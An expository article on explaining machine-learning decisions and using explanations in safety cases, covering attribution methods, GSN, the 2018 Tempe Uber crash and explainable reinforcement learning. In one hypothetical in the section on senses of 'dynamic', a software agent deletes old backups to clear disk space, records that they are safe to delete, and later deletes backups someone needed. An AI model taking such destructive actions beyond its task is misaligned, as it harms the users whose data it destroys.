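# Explaining machine-learning decisions that change over time, and what such explanations can prove about safety

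## Learned decisions, explanations and safety cases

An explanation of a machine-learning decision describes, in terms a person can follow, why a model produced an output or how it produces outputs in general. Engineers want explanations for cars, aircraft functions, medical devices and software agents that act on the output of learned models, because hardly anyone can read a learned model directly. A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. British regulators have long required safety cases from the operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. People disagree about how much explanations can contribute to safety cases, and they disagree more when decisions change over time, because an explanation of last month's model may be wrong about this month's.

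### Behaviour from data

Engineers who build conventional software for a critical system write down the requirements, refine them into a design, turn the design into code and test the parts as they put them together. *Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) describes how this life cycle gives assurance by letting engineers verify that the finished system meets the original requirements.

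In supervised learning, developers collect pairs of inputs and correct outputs, (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ), and assume that some unknown function f, which nobody writes down, links each x to its y. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the parameters of another function, h, until its outputs on the examples are close to the correct ones. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this as replacing detailed software specifications with representative data sets. Its worked example is a detector that finds stop signs in video from a car's camera. A single high-definition frame holds more than six million numbers, and developers use learning for such tasks because no engineer can write a rule that picks out stop signs from that many numbers.

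Safety engineers can still set requirements for how a model behaves. Paterson and colleagues require their detector to find any stop sign on the car's planned path in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of it, and to have less than a 1% chance per frame of reporting a sign that does not exist. But engineers cannot trace either requirement to the part of the model that meets it, as they could with ordinary code. They must therefore rely mostly on testing, and no test set covers every combination of rain, glare, dirt and foliage found on the open road. The model may also depend on features that no person would use. For example, noise too faint for a human to see can change how an image classifier labels an object.

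Suppose a car with such a detector brakes hard on an open road, and the driver behind only just avoids a collision. The detector had mislabelled a red, eight-sided logo on an advertising board as a stop sign. Why did the car brake?

### Ways of explaining one braking car

The answer is easiest to find if the detector is a model simple enough to read. It could be a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no tests on a few measured properties of each object, such as how red it is, how many straight edges it has and how high it stands. An engineer could follow the branch that the board took and find that the tree tests colour and edges but never size. The engineer needs no approximation, because the model itself is the explanation. Some researchers, including the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, hold that high-stakes decisions should rest only on models of this kind. McDermid and colleagues instead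 see a trade-off, since simple models are less powerful and may do the job badly. The trade-off is steep for camera images, and developers nearly always choose neural networks, which pass the image through many layers of arithmetic with millions of parameters or more.

The most popular methods for explaining networks produce attributions, which are scores for how much each input feature contributed to the output. For an image, the scores form a heat map, which in this case might highlight the red logo. An engineer can get a score by covering a patch of the image, running the model again and recording how far the probability of "stop sign" falls. LIME makes many such altered copies of one input and fits a simple model, often a linear one, to the results. This assumes that a simple model can approximate the complex one for inputs close to the original.

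Another approach uses the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, a rule for sharing a joint gain among players according to what each one adds, averaged over every order in which they could join. Suppose the board has only two features, its red colour and its eight-sided outline. The detector gives "stop sign" a probability of 0.05 with neither feature present, 0.40 with the colour alone, 0.25 with the outline alone and 0.90 with both. The colour adds 0.35 if it is added first and 0.65 if it is added second, so its score is the average, 0.50. The outline adds 0.20 or 0.50, so it scores 0.35. The scores sum to 0.85, the difference between the probability with both features and the probability with neither. With n features there are 2ⁿ combinations to try, so practical tools such as SHAP approximate the scores. The scores also depend on how the colour is removed, because someone has to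 choose whether a colourless board is grey, white or blurred.

Gradient methods cost less computing time. They take the derivative of the output with respect to each pixel, that is, how much the output would move if the pixel changed slightly. A refinement called integrated gradients starts from a baseline image x′, often plain black, and adds up the derivatives on the straight path to the real image x. The score of pixel i is

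(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα,

where F is the model's output. Companies that build driving systems often attach maps of this sort to a finished perception network, according to *Vision-Language Cross-Attention for Real-Time Autonomous Driving* (2025). The maps can be hard to use. A glow over the logo leaves open whether the colour, the outline or the lettering did the work, and *Multimodal Framework for Explainable Autonomous Driving* (2025) repeats an earlier survey's complaint that such maps often lack the semantic depth a non-expert needs.

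A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the decision. For example, the car would have driven on if the logo had been blue. An algorithm finds such a change by searching for the input closest to the real one that gets a different output, though researchers have not agreed on how to measure closeness. A similar search finds adversarial examples, such as a stop sign with noise that no person would notice but that makes the detector miss the sign. Adversarial examples expose a weakness more than they explain a decision, and developers mainly use them in training to make the model more robust.

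The cause may also lie in the training data. Influential examples are the training inputs that most affected the model's parameters. The direct way to find them is to delete an input, retrain the model and see what changes. This is impractical for large data sets, so researchers usually estimate the effect mathematically. For the braking car, the search might return a few dozen photographs of decorative stop signs on shop fronts, all mislabelled as real stop signs. An engineer could then correct the labels.

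Each layer of the network turns the image into a list of numbers, and researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect a concept from those numbers. Using labelled pictures of roadside signs and of billboards, they could train a probe for "part of an advertisement". If the probe fires on the frames before the car braked, the network had the information that should have prevented the mistake but made too little use of it. If the probe doesn't fire, the result is harder to interpret, because the network may not have represented the difference or may have represented it in a form that a simple classifier cannot detect.

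Finally, some models write an explanation before or alongside their output. A driving model might brake and print that it is slowing for a stop sign on the right. *Vision-Language Cross-Attention for Real-Time Autonomous Driving* favours designs that produce the action and the sentence in a single run of the network, arguing that this removes any mismatch between them. A single run does not guarantee that, because the sentence and the brake command may still depend on different parts of the computation. An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes what the model computes, and faithfulness is in question for every method here except the readable tree.

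Most of these answers are local explanations, which concern one decision. A global explanation concerns the model's behaviour as a whole, for instance that the detector relies far more on colour than on shape across all the images it processes. One global method is permutation importance, in which the engineer shuffles the values of one feature across the data set and measures how much worse the model performs. McDermid and colleagues report that local methods are far more common than global ones for complex models. This is a problem for safety because a local explanation covers only one decision, while a claim that a detector is safe covers every decision it will make in its operating domain, the conditions in which it is meant to work.

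The kind of explanation people need also depends on when they need it. A regulator deciding whether to approve the system needs explanations of the model as a whole before it makes any decisions. A doctor weighing a model's recommendation needs a local explanation during the decision, while there is still time to reject the advice. An accident investigator needs explanations afterward, probably of both kinds. McDermid and colleagues doubt that an explanation at the moment of decision would be useful in practice to people in self-driving cars, and their doubt seems well founded for a car that brakes in under a second.

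### Safety cases

A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, gives as an example the claim that it is safe to restart a reactor with its graphite in its current condition and run it for a stated number of years. Evidence is information that shows a claim is true. The argument connects the two, often through a chain of smaller claims ending in one that the evidence can settle. The guide adds that evidence has no value unless it links to a claim. By that standard, heat maps explaining a model's decisions have no value in a safety case until they are linked to a claim.

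Many engineers draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), defined in the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). A small fragment for the stop-sign detector needs four boxes.

| Element | Shape | Text | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal 1 | Rectangle | False reports of stop signs do not add unacceptably to the risk of rear-end collisions | Top of the fragment |
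| Context 1 | Rounded box | UK roads, with rain, fog and glare within stated ranges | Hollow-headed arrow from Goal 1 |
| Goal 2 | Rectangle | The detector reports a non-existent stop sign with a probability below 1% in each frame | Solid-headed arrow from Goal 1 |
| Solution 1 | Circle | Results on test images that the developers did not use | Solid-headed arrow from Goal 2 |

Goals are claims, and solutions point to evidence. The solid arrows show what supports each claim, and where a goal splits into several, a parallelogram called a strategy can record the reasoning behind the split. The diagram helps a critic see which steps to challenge. At 30 frames a second, a rate of 1% permits about 18 false reports a minute, so Goal 1 needs a further claim that the software downstream ignores a false report lasting a single frame. Even that claim would not cover the advertising board, which may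 fool the detector in every frame while it is in view. Those errors will barely affect an average over a test set with few such boards. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group cautions that using the notation does not establish that an argument is true.

The formal practice of making safety cases began in the nuclear industry. Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016) write in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* that it was the first industry in Britain to adopt them, with the Nuclear Installations Act 1965. They also trace the requirement to a 1959 Act that followed the fire at the Windscale reactor and that Parliament revised in 1965. Today, operators must meet the requirement as a condition of the site licences they hold under the 1965 Act, according to Office for Nuclear Regulation guidance. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, credit the later theory to work in the 1990s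 at the University of York and the consultancy Adelard, which drew on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of everyday argument.

A long safety case can still be wrong. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan when leaking fuel met a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. A safety case completed not long before had declared the aircraft safe. Haddon-Cave (2017) recalls in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that his inquiry into the loss found that 40% of the risks in that case had no proper closure or mitigation, including the fatal one, and that most of the engineers who maintained the aircraft did not know the document existed. There is also little systematic evidence that safety cases make systems safer than other approaches would. Habli and colleagues, who work on safety cases, call the evidence base poor but point out that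 any safety method is hard to evaluate.

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out what is probably the best-developed method for building safety cases for learned components. The method, developed at York, starts from safety requirements that engineers have drawn from an analysis of the whole system's hazards, the states that could lead to harm. Developers then work through six stages: they set the scope, translate the requirements into terms a model can meet, specify and check the data, train the model, verify it on data kept apart from its development, and integrate it into the system. They close each stage by filling in a GSN template, and the completed templates make up the component's safety case. In one example, the requirement to identify pedestrians near a crossing in their correct position becomes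 a rule that no box the detector draws may be more than 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that would hold the whole pedestrian. Much depends on this translation, and someone has to justify it. Verification in AMLAS rests on testing and, where feasible, mathematical proof, and there is no separate stage for explanation. The method is also aimed mainly at models whose training ends before they enter service, which leaves open how to keep a safety case valid when the model changes later.

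### Four reasons to explain

The Centre for Assuring Autonomy, a research centre at York, gives four reasons why assurance may require explanations of a system's decisions. A regulator or assessor may want a particular decision justified. Developers may need to know why a model made an error before they can correct it. They may also use explanations to find the most effective way to improve performance. Finally, they may want to know which parameters or characteristics significantly affect what the model learns.

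Explanation methods have least to offer on justification, which seems closest to what a safety case needs. McDermid and colleagues distinguish describing how a prediction came about from giving good reasons for it, and argue that explanation methods do only the former. A heat map can show that the red logo changed the detector's output, but not that braking for red logos was reasonable or that 1% was the right limit. Those reasons have to come from the people who chose the data and the thresholds.

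Developers mostly use explanations to correct and improve models. If they trace an error to mislabelled photographs of shop fronts, they relabel the photographs and retrain the model. The safety case then cites the retrained model's test results, which would be equally strong evidence if someone had found the bad labels by luck.

Explanations are more promising as a way to discover possible problems. McDermid and colleagues describe two neural networks that predict whether an intensive-care patient will be ready to come off a ventilator within the next hour. On 231 patient admissions, they were almost equally accurate, at 86.5% and 87.1%. The researchers then applied DeepLIFT, an attribution method that compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a neutral reference input. In the first network, DeepLIFT assigned almost no importance to age, gender or ethnicity and more to things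 a clinician would consider, such as the depth of the patient's breaths. In the second, it assigned more importance to age and gender. A regulator who saw only the accuracy figures would have had no reason to ask about this difference. Still, the researchers warn against concluding that the first network is less biased, because blinding a model to a characteristic rarely removes the risk of bias. The importance scores are a good reason to run another test, but the evidence about safety would come from that test.

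Perhaps that undersells explanations. McDermid and colleagues doubt that assurance for machine learning will ever be as rigorous as it is for conventional software, and they expect that explanation may fill part of the gap, since it shows how a machine makes decisions that people used to make. *Output Type Before Quality* (2026) proposes a rubric, derived from standards, for which explanations are admissible in arguments about the safety of autonomous driving. A team could have all four of York's reasons for explaining why the car braked and still have no evidence to put in the circle at the bottom of the diagram. Which of those reasons, if any, yields evidence of safety?

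## What it means for a learned decision to be dynamic

Whether an explanation can serve as evidence of safety depends first on what it has to explain. To explain why the car braked at an advertising board, an engineer could study one output of one model, but decisions that change over time often require more than that. People call such decisions dynamic, but the word has at least five meanings, and an explanation that suits one may be useless for another.

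### Five senses of "dynamic"

In the table below, h is the model, x is an input, y is the correct output, and m is whatever the system has stored. P(x) describes how often each input occurs, and P(y given x) describes which outputs are correct for it.

| What changes | In symbols | What someone has to explain |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs (input drift) | P(x) changes, while P(y given x) and h stay the same | One output, for an input unlike those in training |
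| The rules of the world (concept drift) | P(y given x) changes, while h stays the same | The difference between what the model does and what is now correct |
| The parameters (model update) | h becomes h′ | The difference between the behaviour of two models |
| The situation that a system builds up as it runs, through tracking, memory or a learned policy | The output depends on x₁, x₂, … up to the present | A sequence, or the policy that produces it |
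| The context or stored notes of an agent | The output is h(x, m), and m changes while h stays the same | The difference between behaviour with and without the notes, and the sequence that produced them |

Input drift is the mildest case. Suppose a company trains its stop-sign detector on pictures from Arizona and then sells it in Norway, where snow covers half of many signs, though they still mean stop. If the detector misses one, an engineer can explain that output with the same local methods as before, because the network is the same. Global explanations may not carry over. Permutation importance, for example, averages over a data set, so the importance of colour may differ between Arizona and Norway even though the model hasn't changed.

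Concept drift is harder to detect from the model alone. Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right on 3 September 1967. If learned models had steered Swedish cars, the correct lane for the same view of an empty road would have changed overnight. An attribution for an unchanged model would have been identical on both days and equally faithful to the model. No method that examines only the model and its input can reveal such a change, so an engineer needs new information about the world, such as freshly labelled examples.

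Model updates are easy to confuse with changes in the input. *Just in Time* (Boer, Deutch and colleagues, 2020) describes a 29-year-old, John, whose bank rejects his loan application. An explanation tool advises him to earn 20% more. He does so within two years, applies again, and learns that his debt is now too high. The bank's criteria have changed, but John has also passed 30, an age after which, in this example, income requirements often loosen and debt requirements tighten. If his age alone made the difference, the model may be the same, and a local explanation of the second rejection is enough. If the bank retrained the model, someone has to explain how the new one differs from the old. John cannot tell which happened. *A Series of Unfortunate Counterfactual Events* (Ferrario and Loi, 2020) points out that explanations of individual outputs usually assume a stable model, which most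 real applications do not have.

A decision can also build up over time while the model and the world's rules stay the same. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) describes an autonomous system as a cycle in which it senses its surroundings, interprets them, decides and acts. Its actions change the surroundings it senses next, so the reason for an action may lie several cycles back. An explanation of a particular accident needs to trace the sequence of cycles that led to it, while an explanation of how the system generally behaves needs to describe its policy, the rule that links each situation to an action.

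Finally, an agent can change its behaviour through text it reads. Suppose a software agent built on a language model keeps a file of notes between tasks. One day a test fails for lack of disk space, so the agent deletes some old backups and notes that backups in that folder are safe to delete. A month later it deletes backups that someone needed. An attribution over the agent's context might correctly point to the note, and running the task again without the note would confirm its effect. But the note exists because of what happened a month earlier. Mathematically, the notes are input, as is the memory of a tracking system, but they can outlast the task that produced them, and nobody will have tested the agent with every note it might write.

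### The collision in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The car was a modified Volvo XC90 that drove itself while a human operator supervised. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. The first detection came from radar, and the classifications after it came from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

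| Seconds before impact | What the software classified the woman as | Path it predicted for her |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating several times | Static and left lane, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
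| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The software predicted an object's path from its tracking history, a record of where the sensors had already detected it, and from a goal typical of its class. The usual goal of a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was to follow that lane, while an unknown object had no goal and counted as static. Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the tracking history. It could not calculate a velocity from a single position, so after nearly every change it treated the woman as a new object that was standing still. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds, the classification had held long enough for a new history to begin. The software then used this short history and the goal of a vehicle or bicycle to predict that she would travel along the lane, when she was in fact walking across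 it.

At 1.5 seconds the software planned to steer around her to the right. Three-tenths of a second later that was no longer possible, and avoiding her would have taken harder braking than the software's limits allowed. Uber defined an emergency as one requiring a deceleration above 7 metres per second squared, or a change in deceleration faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software held back braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The software did not alert the operator that the delay had begun.

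The delay ended 0.2 seconds before impact. The car still could not avoid a collision within the limits, and Uber had not designed the software to brake hard just to make one less severe, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator, who had been looking down for about five of the last six seconds, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

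Suppose an engineer had computed an attribution for every frame. At 2.6 seconds, the highest scores might have fallen on the bicycle's wheels and frame. That would have correctly explained the label, and even been reassuring, since there really was a bicycle. An attribution for the predicted path would have come closer to the problem. It would have correctly attributed the "static" prediction entirely to the woman's current position and her new label. Her positions over the previous three seconds would have had no score, because the software had excluded them before it made the prediction. Each explanation could therefore have been faithful to the calculation and still have omitted the cause.

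Someone who compares the frames in order can see the cause, which is that the prediction falls back to "static" when the label changes. They can then ask what the software would have predicted if it had kept the history, a question that no single frame would prompt. Uber later changed the software to keep the history. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the company replayed the sensor data through a September 2018 version of the software and reported that it classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and began to brake more than 4 seconds before it.

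That simulation does not show how much the tracking history mattered, because the new version contained other changes. For example, unlike the old version, it could assign pedestrians the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. The NTSB attributes the failed prediction to three things together: the software never classified the woman as a pedestrian, it dropped her tracking history, and it could not assign her that goal. A replay that changed only the rule about history would have been better evidence of the history's effect.

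None of the other senses of "dynamic" fits the case well. Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators had occasionally encountered people crossing mid-block, so a crossing pedestrian was not a new kind of input. The rules of the road had not changed, and nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that the software changed during the trip. The rule that discarded the history was designed into the system, so an engineer who explained only the learned classifier would have missed it, however many frames they examined.

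The sequence inside the software explains only part of the accident. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking. In Volvo's simulations, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations. The NTSB traced much of this to an inadequate safety culture at Uber.

### Explaining learned policies

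Engineers could read the rule that discarded the tracking history, but in reinforcement learning there may be no such rule. An agent tries actions, receives rewards, and gradually learns a policy π that gives an action a for each state s, where a state is the information available to the agent at that moment. Many agents also learn Q(s, a), the total reward they can expect if they take action a in state s and follow the policy afterwards. Neural networks usually represent both functions.

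*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) sorts more than 250 papers by whether they explain a whole policy, a particular sequence or a single action. One way to explain a policy is to summarise its behaviour. The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm does this by using the agent's Q-values to find the states where the choice of action matters most, then showing a short clip of what the agent did before and after each one. A viewer can learn a lot about an agent from a few such clips. However, if a dangerous habit appears in states that the agent values wrongly, the algorithm may never select them.

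Another way is to distil the policy into a decision tree. Researchers record many states and the action the network chose in each, then fit a tree that predicts those actions. Trees are the most common readable substitute in Saulières's survey, with 17 papers. One tree had 1.1% as many parameters as the network it imitated. Small trees can still be hard to read, because many of them test a weighted sum of features at each branch instead of a single feature. Other researchers first convert the raw image into a list of objects and their positions, so that a branch can test the position of a ball, for example. The tree is still a separate model, so it explains the network only where the two agree.

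A counterfactual explanation of a single action presents a counterfactual state, a nearby situation in which the agent would have acted differently. Saulières gives an example from the video game Ms. Pac-Man, in which the agent moved right and the explanation had to show when it would have moved left. One method produced a screen without Ms. Pac-Man, which may well have changed the network's output but tells a person almost nothing. A newer method placed her safely in the left part of the maze.

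Some methods include time in the explanation. A Q-value adds up expected future rewards, so it doesn't show when each one is expected. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) splits the total into the outcome expected at each future step, up to a chosen horizon. For instance, a car's planner might give the same value to two manoeuvres, one with a small risk now and the other with a larger risk in four seconds. The decomposition would show when each risk is expected.

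These methods mostly summarise behaviour or look ahead from a decision. An accident investigator has to look back along one sequence, and Saulières finds the least research on this, with only 13 papers. One describes a model that predicts the final reward of an episode and marks the moments that contributed most, such as those at which an agent lost a game of Pong. Six others compare what the agent did with a sequence in which one or more actions were different. The Tempe investigation needed a similar comparison, but with a change to the software's memory instead of its action.

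It is hard to say which methods work best, since only 55 of the 238 papers that Saulières counts as directly about explaining such agents compare their method with another. But researchers have tested some of the conclusions people draw from explanations. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined saliency maps, which are attribution heat maps for the frames of a game. In 90 papers, they found 46 claims about agents' behaviour based on these maps. Only three of the claims came with additional or more direct experimental evidence.

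Atrey and colleagues then tested some claims of this type. In Breakout, a player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall, and a good tactic is to open a tunnel so that the ball gets behind the wall. Saliency maps often highlight the tunnel, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim there. Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, which moved the tunnel. If the agent had learned to aim at the tunnel, the highlighting should have moved with it and stayed about as strong. Instead, it grew weaker when they moved the tunnel left and stronger when they moved it right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the pattern.

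In a second game, Amidar, the maps highlighted the score displayed on the screen, so perhaps the agent was using the score to work out where it was in a memorised route. The researchers tampered with the display, for example by freezing the score or replacing it with random numbers. The agent then collected different amounts of reward, typically because it died early, but the highlighting over the score hardly changed. The maps had therefore pointed to something that mattered, but they could not show how the agent used the score or how badly it would play when the score was wrong.

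In a third experiment, Atrey and colleagues tested whether enemies glow more brightly on the saliency map as they approach the player, and found almost no relation between distance and brightness. They conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but cannot establish them. Their evidence comes from two games and one training method. In Breakout, the map may be misleading, or the agent may respond to tunnels only on one side of the screen. Either possibility contradicts the simple explanation that the agent aims at tunnels. The researchers also warn that their method would work poorly for repeated interventions on agents with internal memory. This is a serious gap because those agents' decisions depend most on what came before.

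More recent work judges explanations by what people or programs can do with them. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, asked users to identify the goal of a Ms. Pac-Man agent, and only one of four explanation methods let them do better than chance. *CausalXRL* (2026) builds a graph of the causes of an agent's actions and scores the graph by how well it predicts those actions. Its gains over rival methods were largest in complex games. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026), a language model reads an explanation and predicts what the agent will do in an unseen state. The method also checks explanations against the agent by editing a state and observing whether the agent's decision changes.

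Predicting a system's decisions is a useful test of an explanation, but a weaker one than finding their cause. An engineer who noticed that Uber's software predicted "static" after most changes of label could have predicted the next time it would do so without knowing that the software had dropped the tracking history. Using an explanation to repair a fault is a tougher test. In *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) propose a benchmark, so far only a plan, in which a coding agent uses an explanation method to find and fix a fault in another agent. The method's score depends on how much reward the repaired agent earns.

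### Borderline cases

Some changes fit more than one sense of "dynamic". Uber's car could drive itself only on routes that the company had mapped in detail, and it used the mapped route as its initial motion plan. Suppose engineers correct the position of a stop line on the map. No learned parameter changes, and any network that takes the map as input receives a new input. But the car now behaves differently in the same scene, because of a change that the company made and could reverse. It makes sense to explain this like a model update, by replaying the same sensor recordings with both maps and accounting for any difference. If a road crew moves the real line and nobody corrects the map, the case is closer to concept drift, because the correct action for the same map entry has changed.

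Raising or lowering the decision threshold also leaves the learned model unchanged. In Boer and colleagues' setup, a model M gives each applicant a score M(x), and the bank approves the loan if the score exceeds a threshold δ. An applicant who scores 0.62 gets the loan when δ is 0.60 but not when δ rises to 0.65. An attribution for the score would be the same in both cases. The decision differs only because the bank raised the threshold, though a counterfactual explanation would now have to show the applicant how to reach a higher score.

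Uber also changed a threshold after the crash, when it raised the jerk limit, which caps how quickly braking can build up, from 5 to 20 metres per second cubed. At the old limit, a car that was not yet braking needed 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum deceleration of 7 metres per second squared. The software detected the emergency in Tempe only 1.2 seconds before impact, so the car could not have reached full braking in time even without the one-second delay. At the new limit, the same build-up takes 0.35 seconds. An engineer can fully explain this difference in behaviour without examining a neural network.

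A new prompt, meaning the text that instructs a language model, is the hardest change to classify, because the same sentence can play different roles depending on who wrote it and how long it lasts. If a user types an unusual request, the model has received a new input, and only one output needs explaining. If a company rewrites the standing instructions that its agent receives before every task, the effect is much like a model update, and the company has to explain how behaviour differs across all the tasks it cares about. If the agent adds a line to its own instructions after a failed task, the explanation also has to include that failure. An engineer can measure the effect of a sentence in a prompt by running the same tasks with and without it, several times each, since many language models choose their words partly at random and two runs with the same prompt may differ.

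## Whether an explanation is true of the model

Running the same task with and without one line of an agent's prompt tests a claim about the agent against its actual behavior. Few explanations are tested this way, and one that reads well may still misdescribe what the model computes. People tend to infer faithfulness, which many papers call fidelity, from signs that don't guarantee it, such as how convincing the explanation sounds, whether it stays the same from one frame to the next, or whether the model made the right decision.

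### Four properties that come apart

Suppose the stop-sign detector relies on colour and outline and never on lettering. The table shows four occasions when it makes a car brake.

| What happens, and the explanation | Faithful | Plausible | Stable | Decision correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car brakes for the advertising board: "The logo is red and eight-sided" | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The car brakes for a real sign: "The sign has the word STOP on it" | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
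| The car brakes for a real sign at the roadside, and a faulty tool highlights the middle of the picture, as it does for every picture | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| The car brakes for a real sign in flickering light, the detector relies on colour in some frames and outline in others, and the explanation changes with it | Yes | Perhaps not | No | Yes |

The explanation about the word STOP is the most worrying for safety. It sounds right and the decision was right, so nobody has a reason to look further, but the detector will still brake for a red octagonal advertisement.

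The faulty tool, which always highlights the middle, would score very well on a measure of stability alone. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) defines a reliability index of 1/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the average difference between an explanation and the explanations the same method gives after small changes to the input, the data or the model. The tool's explanation never changes, so its Δ is zero and it gets the maximum score of 1. Sengupta and colleagues offer the index to complement measures of faithfulness, not replace them.

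### How researchers test faithfulness

An engineer can test an attribution by removing high-scoring features and measuring how far the output falls. In the earlier example, the logo's colour scored 0.50 and its outline 0.35. Removing only the colour lowers the probability of "stop sign" from 0.90 to 0.25, and removing only the outline lowers it to 0.40, which is consistent with the colour's higher score. A fair test also removes low-scoring features to check that the output barely changes.

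The weakness of this test is that part of the fall may be the detector's reaction to a strange picture, since a grey logo may resemble nothing in the training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by hiding random words throughout training, so that the model learns what a missing word looks like. An engineer who receives a finished detector can't do this. The test also favours methods that work the same way, such as scores computed by covering patches.

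Another test checks whether an explanation depends on the model at all. The engineer replaces the network's trained parameters with random numbers and computes the heat map again. This erases everything the network learned, so a map that described its computation should change beyond recognition. *Sanity checks for saliency maps*, published by Julius Adebayo and colleagues in 2018, introduced this test and showed that some popular methods still produced much the same map. Passing the test proves little, however, because a method can depend on the parameters and still misdescribe what they do.

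Madsen and colleagues point out that a model may never use the information that a probe detects, so to test an explanation in terms of concepts, the engineer has to intervene inside the network. If the probe for "part of an advertisement" fires, the engineer can strengthen or weaken that pattern in the layer while the network processes a frame, and record whether the probability of "stop sign" changes. If it stays at 0.90 either way, the detector probably did not use the pattern. A large effect is harder to interpret than no effect, because the edited activity may be as unnatural as the grey logo.

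Researchers can intervene on a model's stated reasoning by editing the text. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short, or removed a step, to see whether it still gave the same answer. If it did, the model had not needed the missing text. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) instead inserts errors to see whether they carry through to what the model writes next. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work that calls reasoning "performative" when the model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer.

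### What one faithful explanation says about other inputs

A local explanation that passes all these tests may still reveal little about the model's other outputs. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2026, first posted in 2025), Günther, Szabados and colleagues find that, for most popular methods, a local explanation supports no safe conclusions about other inputs unless one knows more about the model.

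Their definition starts from what a person already knows. Let F be the class of functions that the model might be, for instance all decision trees. The person sees the output at an input x₀, which leaves the smaller class F_predict, the functions in F with that output at x₀. The explanation then leaves F_explain, the functions that also have that explanation at x₀. Now draw a random sample S of n inputs. The explanation is informative if, for large enough samples,

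Pr( F_explain restricted to S is strictly smaller than F_predict restricted to S ) > 0.

The explanation must have some chance of ruling out at least one pattern of outputs on the sample that the prediction alone allowed. This is a low bar, but an explanation that just repeats the model's output fails it, even though it is perfectly faithful.

A small function shows how a gradient can fail too. Suppose a model sets brake pressure from the speed at which a car is closing on an obstacle, both on a scale from 0 to 1. One possible model is f(x) = x, which brakes harder the faster the car approaches. Another is

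g(x) = x − 0.001 sin(3000(x − 0.5)).

The outputs of f and g never differ by more than 0.001, which no passenger would feel, and both are 0.5 at x = 0.5. But the gradient of f there is 1, and the gradient of g is 1 − 0.001 × 3000 = −2. The gradient of −2 is correct and entirely faithful, but it suggests that the car brakes more gently the faster it approaches. Anyone who relied on it would expect a pressure of 0.48 at x = 0.51, but the model gives about 0.511.

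A reassuring gradient at an input x₀ does not show that a model is safe, because it rules out no pattern of outputs, however dangerous, on a finite set of test inputs. There is always a gap between x₀ and the nearest other test input. Given any differentiable function with the right output at x₀, someone can change it only within that gap so that its gradient at x₀ matches the one in the explanation and its output there stays the same. Explanations at more points do not help, because someone can make the same kind of change around any finite number of points.

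Günther and colleagues prove similar results for other methods, including anchors. An anchor is a rule, such as "red and more than two metres high", for which most inputs that satisfy it get the same label as the input being explained.

| Method | Uninformative if the model may be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function, even one with a limit on how steep it is | There are limits on the gradient and on how fast it changes |
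| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | The tree has a known maximum depth |
| Anchor | A tree of any depth, when the rule has exceptions | The tree has a known maximum depth, or the rule has no exceptions |
| Counterfactual | A tree of any depth or any continuous function, when nothing guarantees that the counterfactual is the closest one | The tree has a known maximum depth, or the counterfactual is the closest one |

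A closest counterfactual is informative because every input nearer to x₀ must get the same label as x₀. Practical search algorithms do not guarantee that the counterfactual they find is the closest. Proving that it is would certify a whole region around x₀, which safety engineers would normally call verification.

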